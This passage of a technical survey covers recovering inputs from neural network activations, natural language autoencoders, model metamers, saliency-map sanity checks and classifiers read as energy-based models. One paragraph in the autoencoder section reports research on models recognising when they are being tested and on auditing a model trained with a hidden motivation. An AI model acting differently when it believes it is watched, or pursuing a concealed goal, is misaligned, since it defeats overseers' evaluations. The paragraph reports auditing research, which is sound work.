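Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the states at every position of one layer, not just the last position. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state to within a small tolerance. It keeps that token, tries candidates for the second position, and continues to the end. With T positions and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, it needs at most T·|V| attempts, whereas an exhaustive search over whole prompts could need |V|^T.

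SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 small in an average of 28 seconds, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order. It also recovered every token on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with their weights rounded to 4 bits, and on average it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary for each token. SIPIT still recovers the tokens when the states contain small errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

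In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also recover text from GPT-2's last-layer states, using a continuous search that commits to a token only at the end. They conclude that these states are as sensitive as the text itself. Recovery from less information is harder. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that a prompt can in principle be recovered from the last state alone, but they leave open how to do this efficiently. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports a method that uses the model's outputs to recover 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens exactly, four times as many as the next-best method.

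### Different, but by how much

Exact recovery and InversionView serve different purposes. SIPIT would work equally well on an activation that the model never uses. The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights (T = 0), so we can't infer what a model has learned from its injectivity.

An exact method could in principle use the activation at the plus sign in the addition model to distinguish 982 from 402, but the model makes practically no use of the difference. For 982+347, the eight nearest samples all had a first number beginning with 98, so the activation seems to encode the first two digits. But Huang and colleagues compared all the possible activations at this point and found that no two were more than 0.0184 apart. With any tolerance above that, the preimage contains every problem. When they replaced the activation with its average over the test set, the probabilities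 of the answer digits hardly changed (a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.000001).

A tolerance is thus a crude test for usable information, and it can hide differences that matter. In the letter-counting model, texts with seven and eight a's were only 0.065 apart before the first MLP, within the tolerance of 0.1. Someone who looked only at that preimage might conclude that the exact count was missing, but the next step more than doubled the distance, and the model's answer depends on the count. The nearby texts show which differences are small at one point in the network, but patching is needed to test whether those differences affect the model's output.

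### Describing an activation in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that produces a description of the activation rather than a possible input. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for bringing the rebuilt activation close to the original, not for making the input recoverable.

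A description can include information that readers would have to guess from a list of similar inputs, such as whether Anthropic's model Claude represents a task as a test. Descriptions indicated awareness of being tested for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and for less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to have a hidden motivation. Auditors without access to the training data identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

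These descriptions are checked less strictly than the texts in InversionView. Huang and colleagues run each text through the model they are studying, which stays fixed. The reconstructor instead trains together with the verbalizer, so the two can settle on wording that identifies an activation without describing it correctly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this objection in detail. Training starts from Claude's summaries of the preceding text, and a penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to their style, which keeps the descriptions readable but doesn't make them true. The rebuilt activations capture about 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals, but this figure doesn't measure whether the descriptions are accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket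 that appeared nowhere in the text. Its researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them with other methods.

In one such confirmation, Claude was writing a couplet, and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments can establish a causal link, but argue that they don't settle whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards a particular output.

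*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) returns to reconstructing the input. It converts one activation into a few artificial tokens, from which a language model writes a text without seeing any question later asked about the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) kept Anthropic's design but let it use several layers and positions, and reduced the number of false claims. They also tested whether the descriptions reveal when a hint has misled a model or when the model has made something up. Scores on all their tests rose early in training, but longer training lowered some of them, as one would expect if a better score for rebuilding activations does not always mean a better description.

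## Testing on people whether a model's equivalent inputs look or sound alike

If two inputs have the same representation in a network, the rest of the network processes them identically, but a person may see or hear nothing in common between them. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) synthesised such inputs for image and speech networks and measured whether people could recognise them. They call these inputs model metamers, after an effect in human colour vision.

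### Metamers in colour vision

Light has a separate intensity at every wavelength, but the human eye measures its colour with only three types of sensor, called cones. If E(λ) is the intensity at wavelength λ and S_k(λ) is the sensitivity of cone type k, that cone's response is

$$c_k = \sum_\lambda S_k(\lambda)\, E(\lambda), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3$$

Suppose we measure light at 31 wavelengths. The cones reduce these 31 numbers to three, which leaves at least 28 independent ways to change the light without changing any cone's response. Lights that differ only in these ways are called metamers. They look the same colour, although an instrument can measure the difference. A computer screen shows a yellow lemon by emitting a mixture of red and green light that produces the same three responses as the light from a real lemon.

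Metameric lights differ physically but look identical, so they belong to the same preimage, with the eye in place of a network layer. Vision scientists used them to find out what the eye measures. As Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) recount in *MAME*, the existence of such lights showed that people do not sense wavelengths directly.

The strict test of a model of vision is to show people a picture next to its model metamer and ask whether they can tell the two apart. Some models of early vision pass this test. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* presents pictures that match a photograph only in brightness, or the strength of its edges and textures, within small windows. Most people find them identical to the photograph while looking at the centre, but the distortions towards the edges are obvious to anyone who looks straight at them.

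An object classifier can't be expected to pass such a test, because it has learned a single task and people can tell two pictures apart by any detail. Feather and colleagues therefore asked only whether people recognise the metamer as the same kind of thing as the original. If people shared all the invariances a network uses for a task, they would recognise all its metamers. A metamer that nobody recognises also fails the strict test, since people could easily tell it from the original.

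### Matching a layer, starting from noise

The procedure is the 2014 pixel search without its penalties. It starts from random noise and searches for an input whose representation matches that of a natural photograph or sound. Each search takes 24,000 steps, and the maximum step size halves every 3,000. Feather and colleagues had to change the gradient when the target was the output of a rectifier. A rectifier passes back no gradient for negative inputs, so when many units start at zero, the search has difficulty activating them. They therefore computed the gradient as if that rectifier passed every input through unchanged.

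They accepted a metamer only if it matched the target more closely than any of a million random pairs of natural images or sounds matched each other, on two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. The network also had to give the metamer the same label as the original, which they had to check because the search finds only approximate matches. A perfect match at one layer would guarantee the same label, because later layers receive only that layer's output.

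Feather and colleagues deliberately left out an image prior because they were testing whether the network's own invariances match human ones. A prior would have added structure that is familiar to people but doesn't come from the network. They argue that such priors made it harder to see how far the networks' invariances are from human ones.

### Recognition by people and by the networks

The image task used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. A participant saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of noise, and then chose one of 16 icons, so random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph, which prevented participants from recognising a metamer because they had seen its original.

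The first experiment had 22 participants and five standard classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. The second had 21 participants and five networks trained on much larger datasets, two of them versions of CLIP. For all ten networks, people recognised metamers from the early layers, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance at the last layers, where many of the pictures look like noise. The networks classified their own metamers about as accurately as the original photographs.

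Carelessness can't explain this. Participants had to pass a practice round and get at least 15 of 16 very easy trials right, and those online recognised natural photographs at least as well as volunteers in an earlier laboratory test, who got 88.8% right. People also weren't making a consistent mistake, such as seeing the cats as dogs. When Feather and colleagues analysed 104 participants' answers, the errors for late-layer metamers agreed no better between two halves of the group than chance would predict.

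For the speech task, 20 people listened to two-second clips and typed the word they heard in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. The metamers came from two networks that recognise spoken words from a cochleagram, a picture modelled on the inner ear that shows how the energy at each pitch changes over time. Listeners' recognition again dropped sharply for metamers from the late layers, which sound like noise.

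HMAX, an older and much shallower model built to imitate cells in the visual cortex, also produced unrecognisable metamers by its last stage, so the problem is not limited to deep networks or learned ones.

### Which changes to a network help

Training on labels might cause this, since it rewards a network for treating everything in a class alike. To test this, Feather and colleagues repeated the image task with four self-supervised networks, including SimCLR. Some of these had more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers than supervised networks of the same design, but at the final layers people's performance was again close to chance. This is more surprising than the result for classifiers, because self-supervised training is designed to produce invariances that people have, such as to cropping and changes of colour, but evidently also produces many that people don't have.

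A preference for texture over shape also does not seem to explain why people could not recognise the metamers. Training on pictures with repainted textures makes a network rely more on shape, but the metamers were as unrecognisable as before.

All five adversarially trained image networks had significantly more recognisable metamers than standard networks did, while training with random changes of the same size had no such benefit. This measures an effect that Engstrom and colleagues had seen by eye. But people still recognised the late-layer metamers less well than natural photographs in every case, and with only 16 options a participant can score well above chance on a badly distorted picture. In the speech networks, perturbing the cochleagram during training worked better than perturbing the sound wave itself.

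Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, robustness correlated only weakly with how recognisable the metamers were, and the correlation was not significant (0.31, p = 0.10). Two variants of AlexNet also differed in recognisability despite resisting attacks about equally well. One imitates the first stage of the visual cortex, and the other blurs its feature maps slightly before shrinking them, which reduces aliasing (the false patterns that appear when fine stripes are sampled too coarsely). People recognised far more of the metamers from the network with less aliasing, especially at its intermediate layers.

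Adversarial examples and unrecognisable metamers reveal opposite faults in a network. An adversarial example differs from the original input in ways that people ignore but that change the network's response, whereas an unrecognisable metamer differs in ways that people notice but that leave the network's response unchanged. Fixing one fault therefore need not fix the other.

Feather and colleagues also tried the 2014 smoothness penalties on a standard AlexNet. The penalties made its metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did, and the matches tended to get worse. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first rectifier layer still met the criteria for a match. Because a penalty improves the pictures partly by making the match worse, the improvement isn't evidence that the network has human invariances.

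### Invariances peculiar to one network

Networks trained on the same task should share these invariances if the task requires them. To test this, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 but did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers of image networks and 144 layers of speech networks, the other networks' average accuracy closely tracked human accuracy, with rank correlations of at least 0.86 for both images and speech.

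Part of that correlation must come from depth alone. Metamers from early layers are near copies of the original, so any competent observer recognises them, and those from later layers are harder for everybody. But the other networks also reproduced differences between networks at the same depth, such as the advantage of the AlexNet with less aliasing. Feather and colleagues conclude that most of the mismatch with people comes from invariances specific to an individual network, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

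So a late layer of a standard classifier responds equivalently to inputs that people do not perceive as equivalent. Its response to a photograph of a dog can match its response to a picture in which nobody sees a dog. We should therefore be cautious about explaining a label by what we notice in the photograph.

The counting argument for AlexNet gives only the average number of images per set of logits, so it doesn't settle whether a classifier must give some static the same logits as a picture of a dog. A classifier could assign all static to a few sets of logits and use the logits for dogs only on pictures of dogs. The gains from adversarial training suggest that networks can at least move in this direction.

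The metamer test can only rule out models of human perception, not confirm them. A network that copied its input unchanged would pass, since its only metamers would be the originals. Even when a model fails, the brain may still have the representation that was tested. Feather and colleagues found that matching the time-averaged power in a set of sound filters produces unrecognisable speech, yet there is good evidence that hearing uses time-averaged statistics like these, along with other information. They also suggest that people may recognise objects without invariant representations. If the brain represents an object's identity and orientation separately, it can identify the object from any angle without discarding the angle.

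### Does the search pick unrepresentative inputs?

A search returns one member of a huge preimage, and that member may be unusual. The search might also fail to reach the preimage, in which case the metamer would prove nothing. The second worry is easier to settle, because in 209 of the 219 image-network layers, the network's final outputs for the metamers and the originals had an average correlation above 0.99, and the small differences in match quality hardly predicted which metamers people recognised.

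Feather and colleagues varied which matching input the search found by generating metamers from four different noise images and trying other optimisation settings. The settings changed the look of the metamers somewhat, but people still recognised few of them. All these searches started from noise, though, and a search that stops at the nearest match will tend to return something noisy. Starting from a photograph would not improve the result for a standard classifier, because its preimage also contains matches that look like the starting photograph, and the search would return one of those.

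Feather and colleagues accept that the search may not sample the preimage evenly. They are right that this can't explain away the mismatch, because a single unrecognisable member of the preimage is enough to show that the network and people disagree. But uneven sampling could distort comparisons between networks if the search finds one network's peculiar invariances more readily than another's.

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, tested how much the search method affects whether equivalent inputs look alike. For each of 100 pictures, they searched for an equivalent input in three ways: with no penalty, with penalties that favour natural-looking pictures, and with a reward for looking as different as possible from the original. They then asked whether the result looked more like the original or the noise the search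 started from. The table gives the percentage closer to the original according to LPIPS, an automatic measure of perceptual distance.

| Network | No penalty | Natural-looking | Deliberately different |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 63 | 79 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, robust VGG16 | 0 | 41 | 1 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 51 | 46 | 14 |

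The starting image made little difference to the result, but the penalty changed it a lot. Even standard networks seem to share some human invariances when the penalty favors natural-looking images, but almost no network does when the search rewards images for looking different. Robust networks therefore also have matching inputs that look wrong, which an ordinary search doesn't find. Nanda and colleagues conclude that comparisons between networks should use the search without a penalty, as Feather and colleagues do.

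LPIPS gives lower figures than human raters here. For the robust ImageNet ResNet-50, when the search had no penalty, human raters put 99.5% of the results closer to the original, roughly twice the LPIPS figure. The last column is also less reliable than the others, because that search maximised LPIPS distance and its results were then evaluated with LPIPS, and the human surveys covered only the search without a penalty.

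### Does it matter if nobody ever uses such inputs?

Cameras don't produce pictures like these metamers. Feather and colleagues themselves point out that training constrains a network only on natural inputs, and that many functions agree on those inputs but differ on others. Such networks often judge ordinary photographs and sounds much as people do.

This objection has some merit. Noise-like members of the preimage get almost no weight in p(x|h), so we learn little from them about which photographs the network confuses in practice. Samples from generators with a learned prior are better for finding that out. The recognisability of a network's metamers also didn't predict its accuracy on unusual but real pictures. On two benchmarks of such pictures, which include blurred photographs and line drawings, the correlation between the two was slightly negative and not significant.

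The objection doesn't refute the claim about the classifier, however, because that claim concerns the function the network computes. Photographs of dogs alone can't show whether a layer's response requires something a person would call a dog. The objection also assumes that nobody chooses inputs on purpose, which doesn't hold for a classifier that strangers can send pictures to.

People might have idiosyncratic invariances too. There may be patterns of static that a particular person would take for a dog, and we can't rule this out because nobody can run a gradient search on a brain. Fairly simple changes to the networks reduced their idiosyncratic invariances considerably, which is the best evidence, though indirect, that such invariances are not a general feature of recognition.

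### Metamers for several networks at once

If the unrecognisable metamers come from quirks of single networks, an input that is a metamer for several networks at once should be easier to recognise. It has to lie in the preimages of all of them, which rules out differences that only one network ignores. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search cycles through a group of networks, working on each for ten steps before switching to the next.

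Metamers made for a group of four convolutional networks, or three robust ones, stayed recognisable even when they matched layers about 80% of the way through. Classifiers outside the group gave the intended label to an average of 42% of late-layer metamers, compared with under 20% in most earlier experiments. The method failed with groups of standard vision transformers. Robust transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks recognised poorly, so metamers should not be judged by how natural they look.

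This fits Feather and colleagues' explanation but doesn't confirm it for people, because Lukas and colleagues ran no human experiment. They relied on other networks and automatic image measures because recognition by other networks had predicted human recognition before. But that correlation came from metamers of single networks. Metamers made to satisfy four networks at once may also exploit quirks that many networks share, just as adversarial examples made for a group of networks transfer better to new ones. Other networks would then recognise these metamers whether or not people could. Outside classifiers also recognised only 48% of the early-layer metamers, which should be close copies of the photographs, so some of the matches were probably poor.

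### Graphs, where there is little for people to see

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The search starts with random node features or random links and changes them until one layer's activations match those of a real graph. If d numbers describe a node and its neighbours, and the layer responds to small changes in only r independent directions, then d − r directions remain free, by the same subtraction that gave 28 for the cones.

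They found graphs with very different features or links whose activations matched, and the differences grew with depth. Changes to the architecture and the training reduced the effect without removing it. They describe the networks as more invariant than people, but people played no part in the test, and it is hard to say what human perception of a citation graph with high-dimensional features would be. The score they used combines the similarity S between the two graphs with the share M of nodes that keep their label:

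$$S M + (1 - S)(1 - M)$$

When a metamer keeps every label, M is 1 and the score equals S. A low score then shows that the network ignores a great deal, which may be a fault or what the task requires.

### Searching from the human side

Kamao and colleagues instead used people's answers to steer the search, which starts at a photograph and moves away from it until a person notices the change. The search moves along the main directions in which texture statistics at three layers of a robust ResNet-50 vary across 1,000 natural images. In each trial, one of eight participants saw the photograph and an altered version for 200 milliseconds each, in random order and away from the centre of gaze, and then had to say which of the two a third picture repeated. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and one mistake made it larger, so the procedure settled at the size of change that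 people detect about 71% of the time.

At 4 degrees from the centre of gaze, that threshold was about 51 units for the first layer, 0.5 for a late intermediate layer and 0.17 for the last layer. One unit is one standard deviation across natural images. These units aren't fully comparable between layers, so Kamao and colleagues also measured how much the pictures had changed. On every measure, people tolerated the largest changes along the first layer's directions. They conclude that the network's early layers match human vision less well than its late ones.

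The two experiments test different things, which explains why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding that people often cannot recognize metamers made from late layers. Feather and colleagues looked for changes that people notice but that leave a network's responses the same. Such changes are rare at early layers, which respond to almost any change. Kamao and colleagues looked for changes that alter a network's responses but that people miss, and the sensitivity of early layers makes these easier to find. Their task also tested whether people can tell two textures apart at a glance, not whether they can name an object. Their method gets closer to human metamers than a search through a network alone, but it explores only the directions of change that the network supplies.

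### Models fitted to the brain

Perhaps the quirks would disappear if the networks had to predict the same brain activity. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used linear fits to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs from each of 80 image classifiers, which came from 15 architecture families. They did this for V1, the first stage of the visual cortex, and hV4, a later one. They then synthesised 9,000 metamers, each keeping the predicted brain response nearly unchanged for every model in one family.

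To test whether metamers made for one family of models also worked for others, they scaled the error so that 0 means identical predicted responses and 1 means the typical squared difference between two unrelated pictures. The average error was 0.09 within the family that a metamer was made for and 0.41 in other families. The low error within a family was expected because the search minimised a similar error for those same models. The higher error in other families means that models fitted to the same brain area differ substantially in their predictions of which changes would leave that area's response the same. The pattern of agreement between families was stable, with an average correlation of 0.87 when the researchers switched to models fitted to a different person's scans.

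The idiosyncratic invariances therefore remain after fitting to the brain, at least when only the final linear step is fitted and the classifier beneath it is left unchanged. Ono and colleagues did not show the metamers to anyone, so we can't tell from the experiment which family is closest to the truth. We could find out by scanning people while they look at these pictures, because at most one of two conflicting predictions about the same picture can be right.

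## Saliency maps and the density implied by a classifier's logits

Reconstructions and metamers explain a classifier by producing new inputs. A saliency map instead uses a single given picture, and usually shows the gradient of a logit with respect to that picture's pixels. If we treat the logits as a measure of how probable each picture is, the gradient also gives the direction in which a picture becomes more probable. A sampler can follow it to draw pictures from the classifier itself, without a decoder or a separately trained density model. The difficulty for both uses is that the logit gradients can change completely while every prediction stays the same.

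### Computing a gradient map

Let f_i(x) be the logit for class i. To make a gradient map, one runs the picture through the network, picks a class (usually the predicted one) and backpropagates from its logit to the pixels. This gives one number for every colour value x_j in the picture:

$$s_j = \frac{\partial f_i(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

If s_j is 3, raising that colour value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. The map shows either the absolute values of these numbers or their signed values, with one colour for positive and another for negative.

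Gradient maps tend to look grainy, and researchers have proposed many variants. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images running from a blank image to the original, then multiplies it by the difference between the two. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every rectifier during the backward pass, which gives much cleaner maps with clear outlines.

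### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map that cleanly outlines a bird may have little to do with the network, even if it looks like a good explanation of the label "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and computing the maps again. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially. They randomized Inception-V3 one block of layers at a time, working down from the logits, until no trained weights were left. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

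Plain gradient maps changed when the network's layers were randomized, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which scores regions of the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed. The paper originally described them as completely unaffected, but Adebayo corrected this in an erratum published with the code. Randomizing the higher layers does not change the map, but randomizing the lower ones distorts it. The map from a fully random network still looked very much like the input.

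For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on the measure. The shape of the bird remained visible after many blocks had been randomized, and much of the ranking of pixels by absolute value remained too. But the signed values lost their correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Another test scrambled the training labels instead of the weights. A network can reach over 95% accuracy on such data only by memorising it, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Plain gradients changed a lot, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence.

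Adebayo and colleagues traced some of this to simple causes. Multiplying the gradient by the input sets a black background to zero, so a digit shows up even if the gradient is random. Convolution has a similar effect. In a network with one small filter, one rectifier layer and a sum, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring units that are active. Within a uniform area, these units are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so even a random filter outlines the object. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced strikingly similar pictures.

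They also cite earlier theoretical work which found that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input. The maps it produces are then closer to rough reconstructions than to measures of sensitivity, and even an untrained network can give good reconstructions.

### Why a useful map can fail

The test is harder to interpret than it first seemed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) covered parts of pictures with blurred patches and compared each map with the resulting change in the predicted probability. By this measure guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the reverse of its ranking under scrambling.

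Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, a common way to compare maps, the structural similarity index, depends on how the values in matching patches vary together. Two maps of unrelated noise score close to zero, so a noisy method passes the test easily whether or not it is informative. Gradients in rectifier networks resemble noise. Second, scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, also limit how much scrambling changes the output. When a single layer of a ResNet-34 was scrambled, the 1,000 logits still correlated with their old values.

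This is a good defence of maps that change little when only the top layers are random, but it can't explain the bird-like map from a fully random network, which has no learned layers left.

The choice of pictures matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contain several objects, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network. In an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the label is often the one with the most edges, so an edge detector and a good explanation will highlight much the same pixels.

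Researchers still run the test, but usually as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing it as necessary but not sufficient. The similarity measure remains a weak point because different measures can disagree. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full scrambling, which suggests the map failed, but the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

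### Reading logits as log-densities

Softmax turns the logits into the probability of each class given the picture. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) use the same logits to define a joint probability for the picture and the class:

$$p(x, y=i) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x))}{Z}$$

Z is the sum of exp(f_j(x)) over all classes j and all possible pictures x, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z for photographs, but it is the same number for every picture. Adding up the classes gives p(x), the probability of the picture alone:

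$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x))}{Z}$$

Dividing the first formula by the second cancels Z and gives back softmax, so this reading agrees with everything the classifier predicts.

To get the density of pictures within one class, divide p(x, y=i) by p(y=i). Neither Z nor p(y=i) depends on the picture, so both vanish when we take the gradient of the logarithm:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y=i) = \nabla_x f_i(x)$$

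The right-hand side is the saliency map, so the map also shows how to make the picture more typical of class i under the density that the logits imply.

Ordinary training does nothing to make that density correct. In the earlier example of two-pixel pictures, the total brightness h ranges from 0 to 6, and a picture is labelled "bright" if h is 4 or more. Logits of 5(h − 3.5) for "bright" and 0 for "dark" label all 16 pictures correctly, with at least 92% confidence. The six bright pictures are equally common, so each should have a probability of 1/6 within its class. But the implied density for "bright" gives the brightest picture, (3,3), a probability of about 98.7%. The implied density for "dark" gives all 16 pictures the same probability, including the six bright ones.

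### Drawing samples from the classifier

Langevin dynamics is a way to draw samples when only the gradient of the log-density is known. It starts from some picture, often noise, and repeats the step

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{\alpha}{2} \nabla_x f_i(x_k) + \varepsilon_k$$

where α is a small step size and ε_k is fresh Gaussian noise with variance α. The gradient pulls the picture towards higher probability and the noise pushes it around. As Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) note in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, leaving out the noise takes the search to a peak of the density, which is very nearly what feature visualisation does.

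A bell curve with variance 1 shows why the noise has to have this size. Its log-density is −x²/2 plus a constant, so the gradient is −x and each step multiplies x by 1 − α/2 before adding noise. The variance V stops changing when

$$V = \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^2 V + \alpha, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V = \frac{1}{1 - \alpha/4}$$

With α = 0.1, the samples have a variance of 1.026, and smaller steps bring it closer to 1. Without noise, x would shrink to zero.

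Grathwohl and colleagues choose the step size and the noise separately for photographs, accepting a biased sampler in exchange for faster training. In the standard settings, each step adds the whole gradient plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The formula requires a standard deviation of about 1.41 for a step of that size, which is about 140 times larger. Their sampler therefore mostly climbs the gradient, and its results are samples in a looser sense than the theory suggests.

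### Training a classifier to be a density model

Grathwohl and colleagues call their approach a joint energy-based model, or JEM. (The energy is minus the log-density, up to a constant.) They train the classifier to maximise

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term on the right is the usual classification objective. The second needs samples, because its gradient with respect to the weights θ is

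$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = \nabla_\theta L(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\left[\nabla_\theta L(x')\right], \qquad L(x) = \log \sum_j \exp(f_j(x))$$

Each update raises L on real photographs and lowers it on pictures the classifier generated. If the two kinds of picture had the same distribution, these changes would cancel on average. To save time, the sampler usually continues from stored samples instead of restarting from noise.

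On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of test pictures correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same type. Most of that gap comes from removing batch normalisation (a step that rescales values using the other pictures in the batch), which by itself raised the error from 4.2% to 6.4%. JEM's samples had an FID of 38.4, while dedicated generators of the time had FIDs of about 25. An earlier energy-based hybrid had a similar FID to JEM, 37.9, but classified only 49.1% of pictures correctly. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, JEM lost two points of accuracy, but its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely.

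The density itself is less dependable. Grathwohl and colleagues reported that JEM consistently gives CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than pictures from other datasets. Knopov (2026) repeated the original training twice in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation* and got nearly the same accuracy, with 92.88% and an FID of 44.46 in the better run. In both runs, the network at first gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than the photographs it had trained on. One run then improved steadily, while the other kept switching between the right order and the wrong one. All four of Knopov's runs, including two with a different sampler, collapsed between epochs 115 and 132. Whether the density ranks images sensibly can therefore depend on the random seed and on when training stops.

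### Why robust classifiers produce recognisable pictures

Robust classifiers are not trained as density models, yet following their gradients from noise produces recognisable objects. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the shape of the logits around real photographs. In an ordinary classifier, the logit of the correct class changes sharply near a photograph and its high values lie elsewhere, so increasing it moves the image away from anything natural. Adversarial training repeatedly finds images near the photograph where that logit is low, called adversarial examples, and raises the logit there until it is high and fairly flat all around the photograph.

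If this is right, random noise should work too, only less efficiently, since it rarely points in the worst direction. Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers with three strengths of noise, and their accuracy on clean pictures was almost the same. The weakest noise led to pictures in which it was hard to make out any object, the middle one to the outline of a ship, and the strongest to recognisable cars, birds and ships. (Feather and colleagues found no benefit for metamers from random changes as small as the adversarial ones, which fits.)

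*A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) gives a different but compatible account, in which adversarial images play the role of JEM's generated samples, which training has to make less probable. When the network classifies an adversarial image of a dog as a cat, the classification loss raises the "dog" logit and lowers the "cat" logit.

Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that doesn't need a density. Natural images occupy a thin region, or manifold, in the space of all images. If a network is less sensitive to changes that leave this region than to changes within it, its gradients lie approximately along the region and look like natural changes. They prove that an ideal classifier has this property and find it in networks made robust in three ways. Too much robustness, however, harms both the gradients and the accuracy.

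### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Recent hybrids combine the two kinds of training. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) adds adversarial training to JEM and keeps the Langevin sampler. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses adversarial training but drops the sampler. Its method, DAT, starts from photographs of unrelated things and alters them with noiseless gradient steps towards a chosen class. The network learns to distinguish these altered images from real photographs while also learning to classify under adversarial attack.

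The table gives their results on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, along with those of EGC, a 2023 hybrid based on diffusion.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| ResNet-50, DAT with up to 15 steps | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ResNet-50, DAT with up to 30 steps | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |
| ConvNeXt-Large, adversarial training only | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 |
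| ConvNeXt-Large, DAT with up to 110 steps | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 |
| EGC | 78.90% | 13.56% | 6.05 |

An FID of 3.29 is a huge advance on JEM, which never got beyond small pictures. It also beats LDM-4-G, a well-known diffusion model from 2022 (3.60), though the best dedicated generator in the comparison reaches 1.73. The price is accuracy, and for the ResNet-50 it is a steep one. The fourth row is a warning against assuming that every robust classifier can generate pictures. There the best number of gradient steps turned out to be zero, so 44.46 is simply the score of the untouched starting photographs. (That network had trained against a different kind of attack from the one in the table, so its 33.38% is not a fair baseline.)

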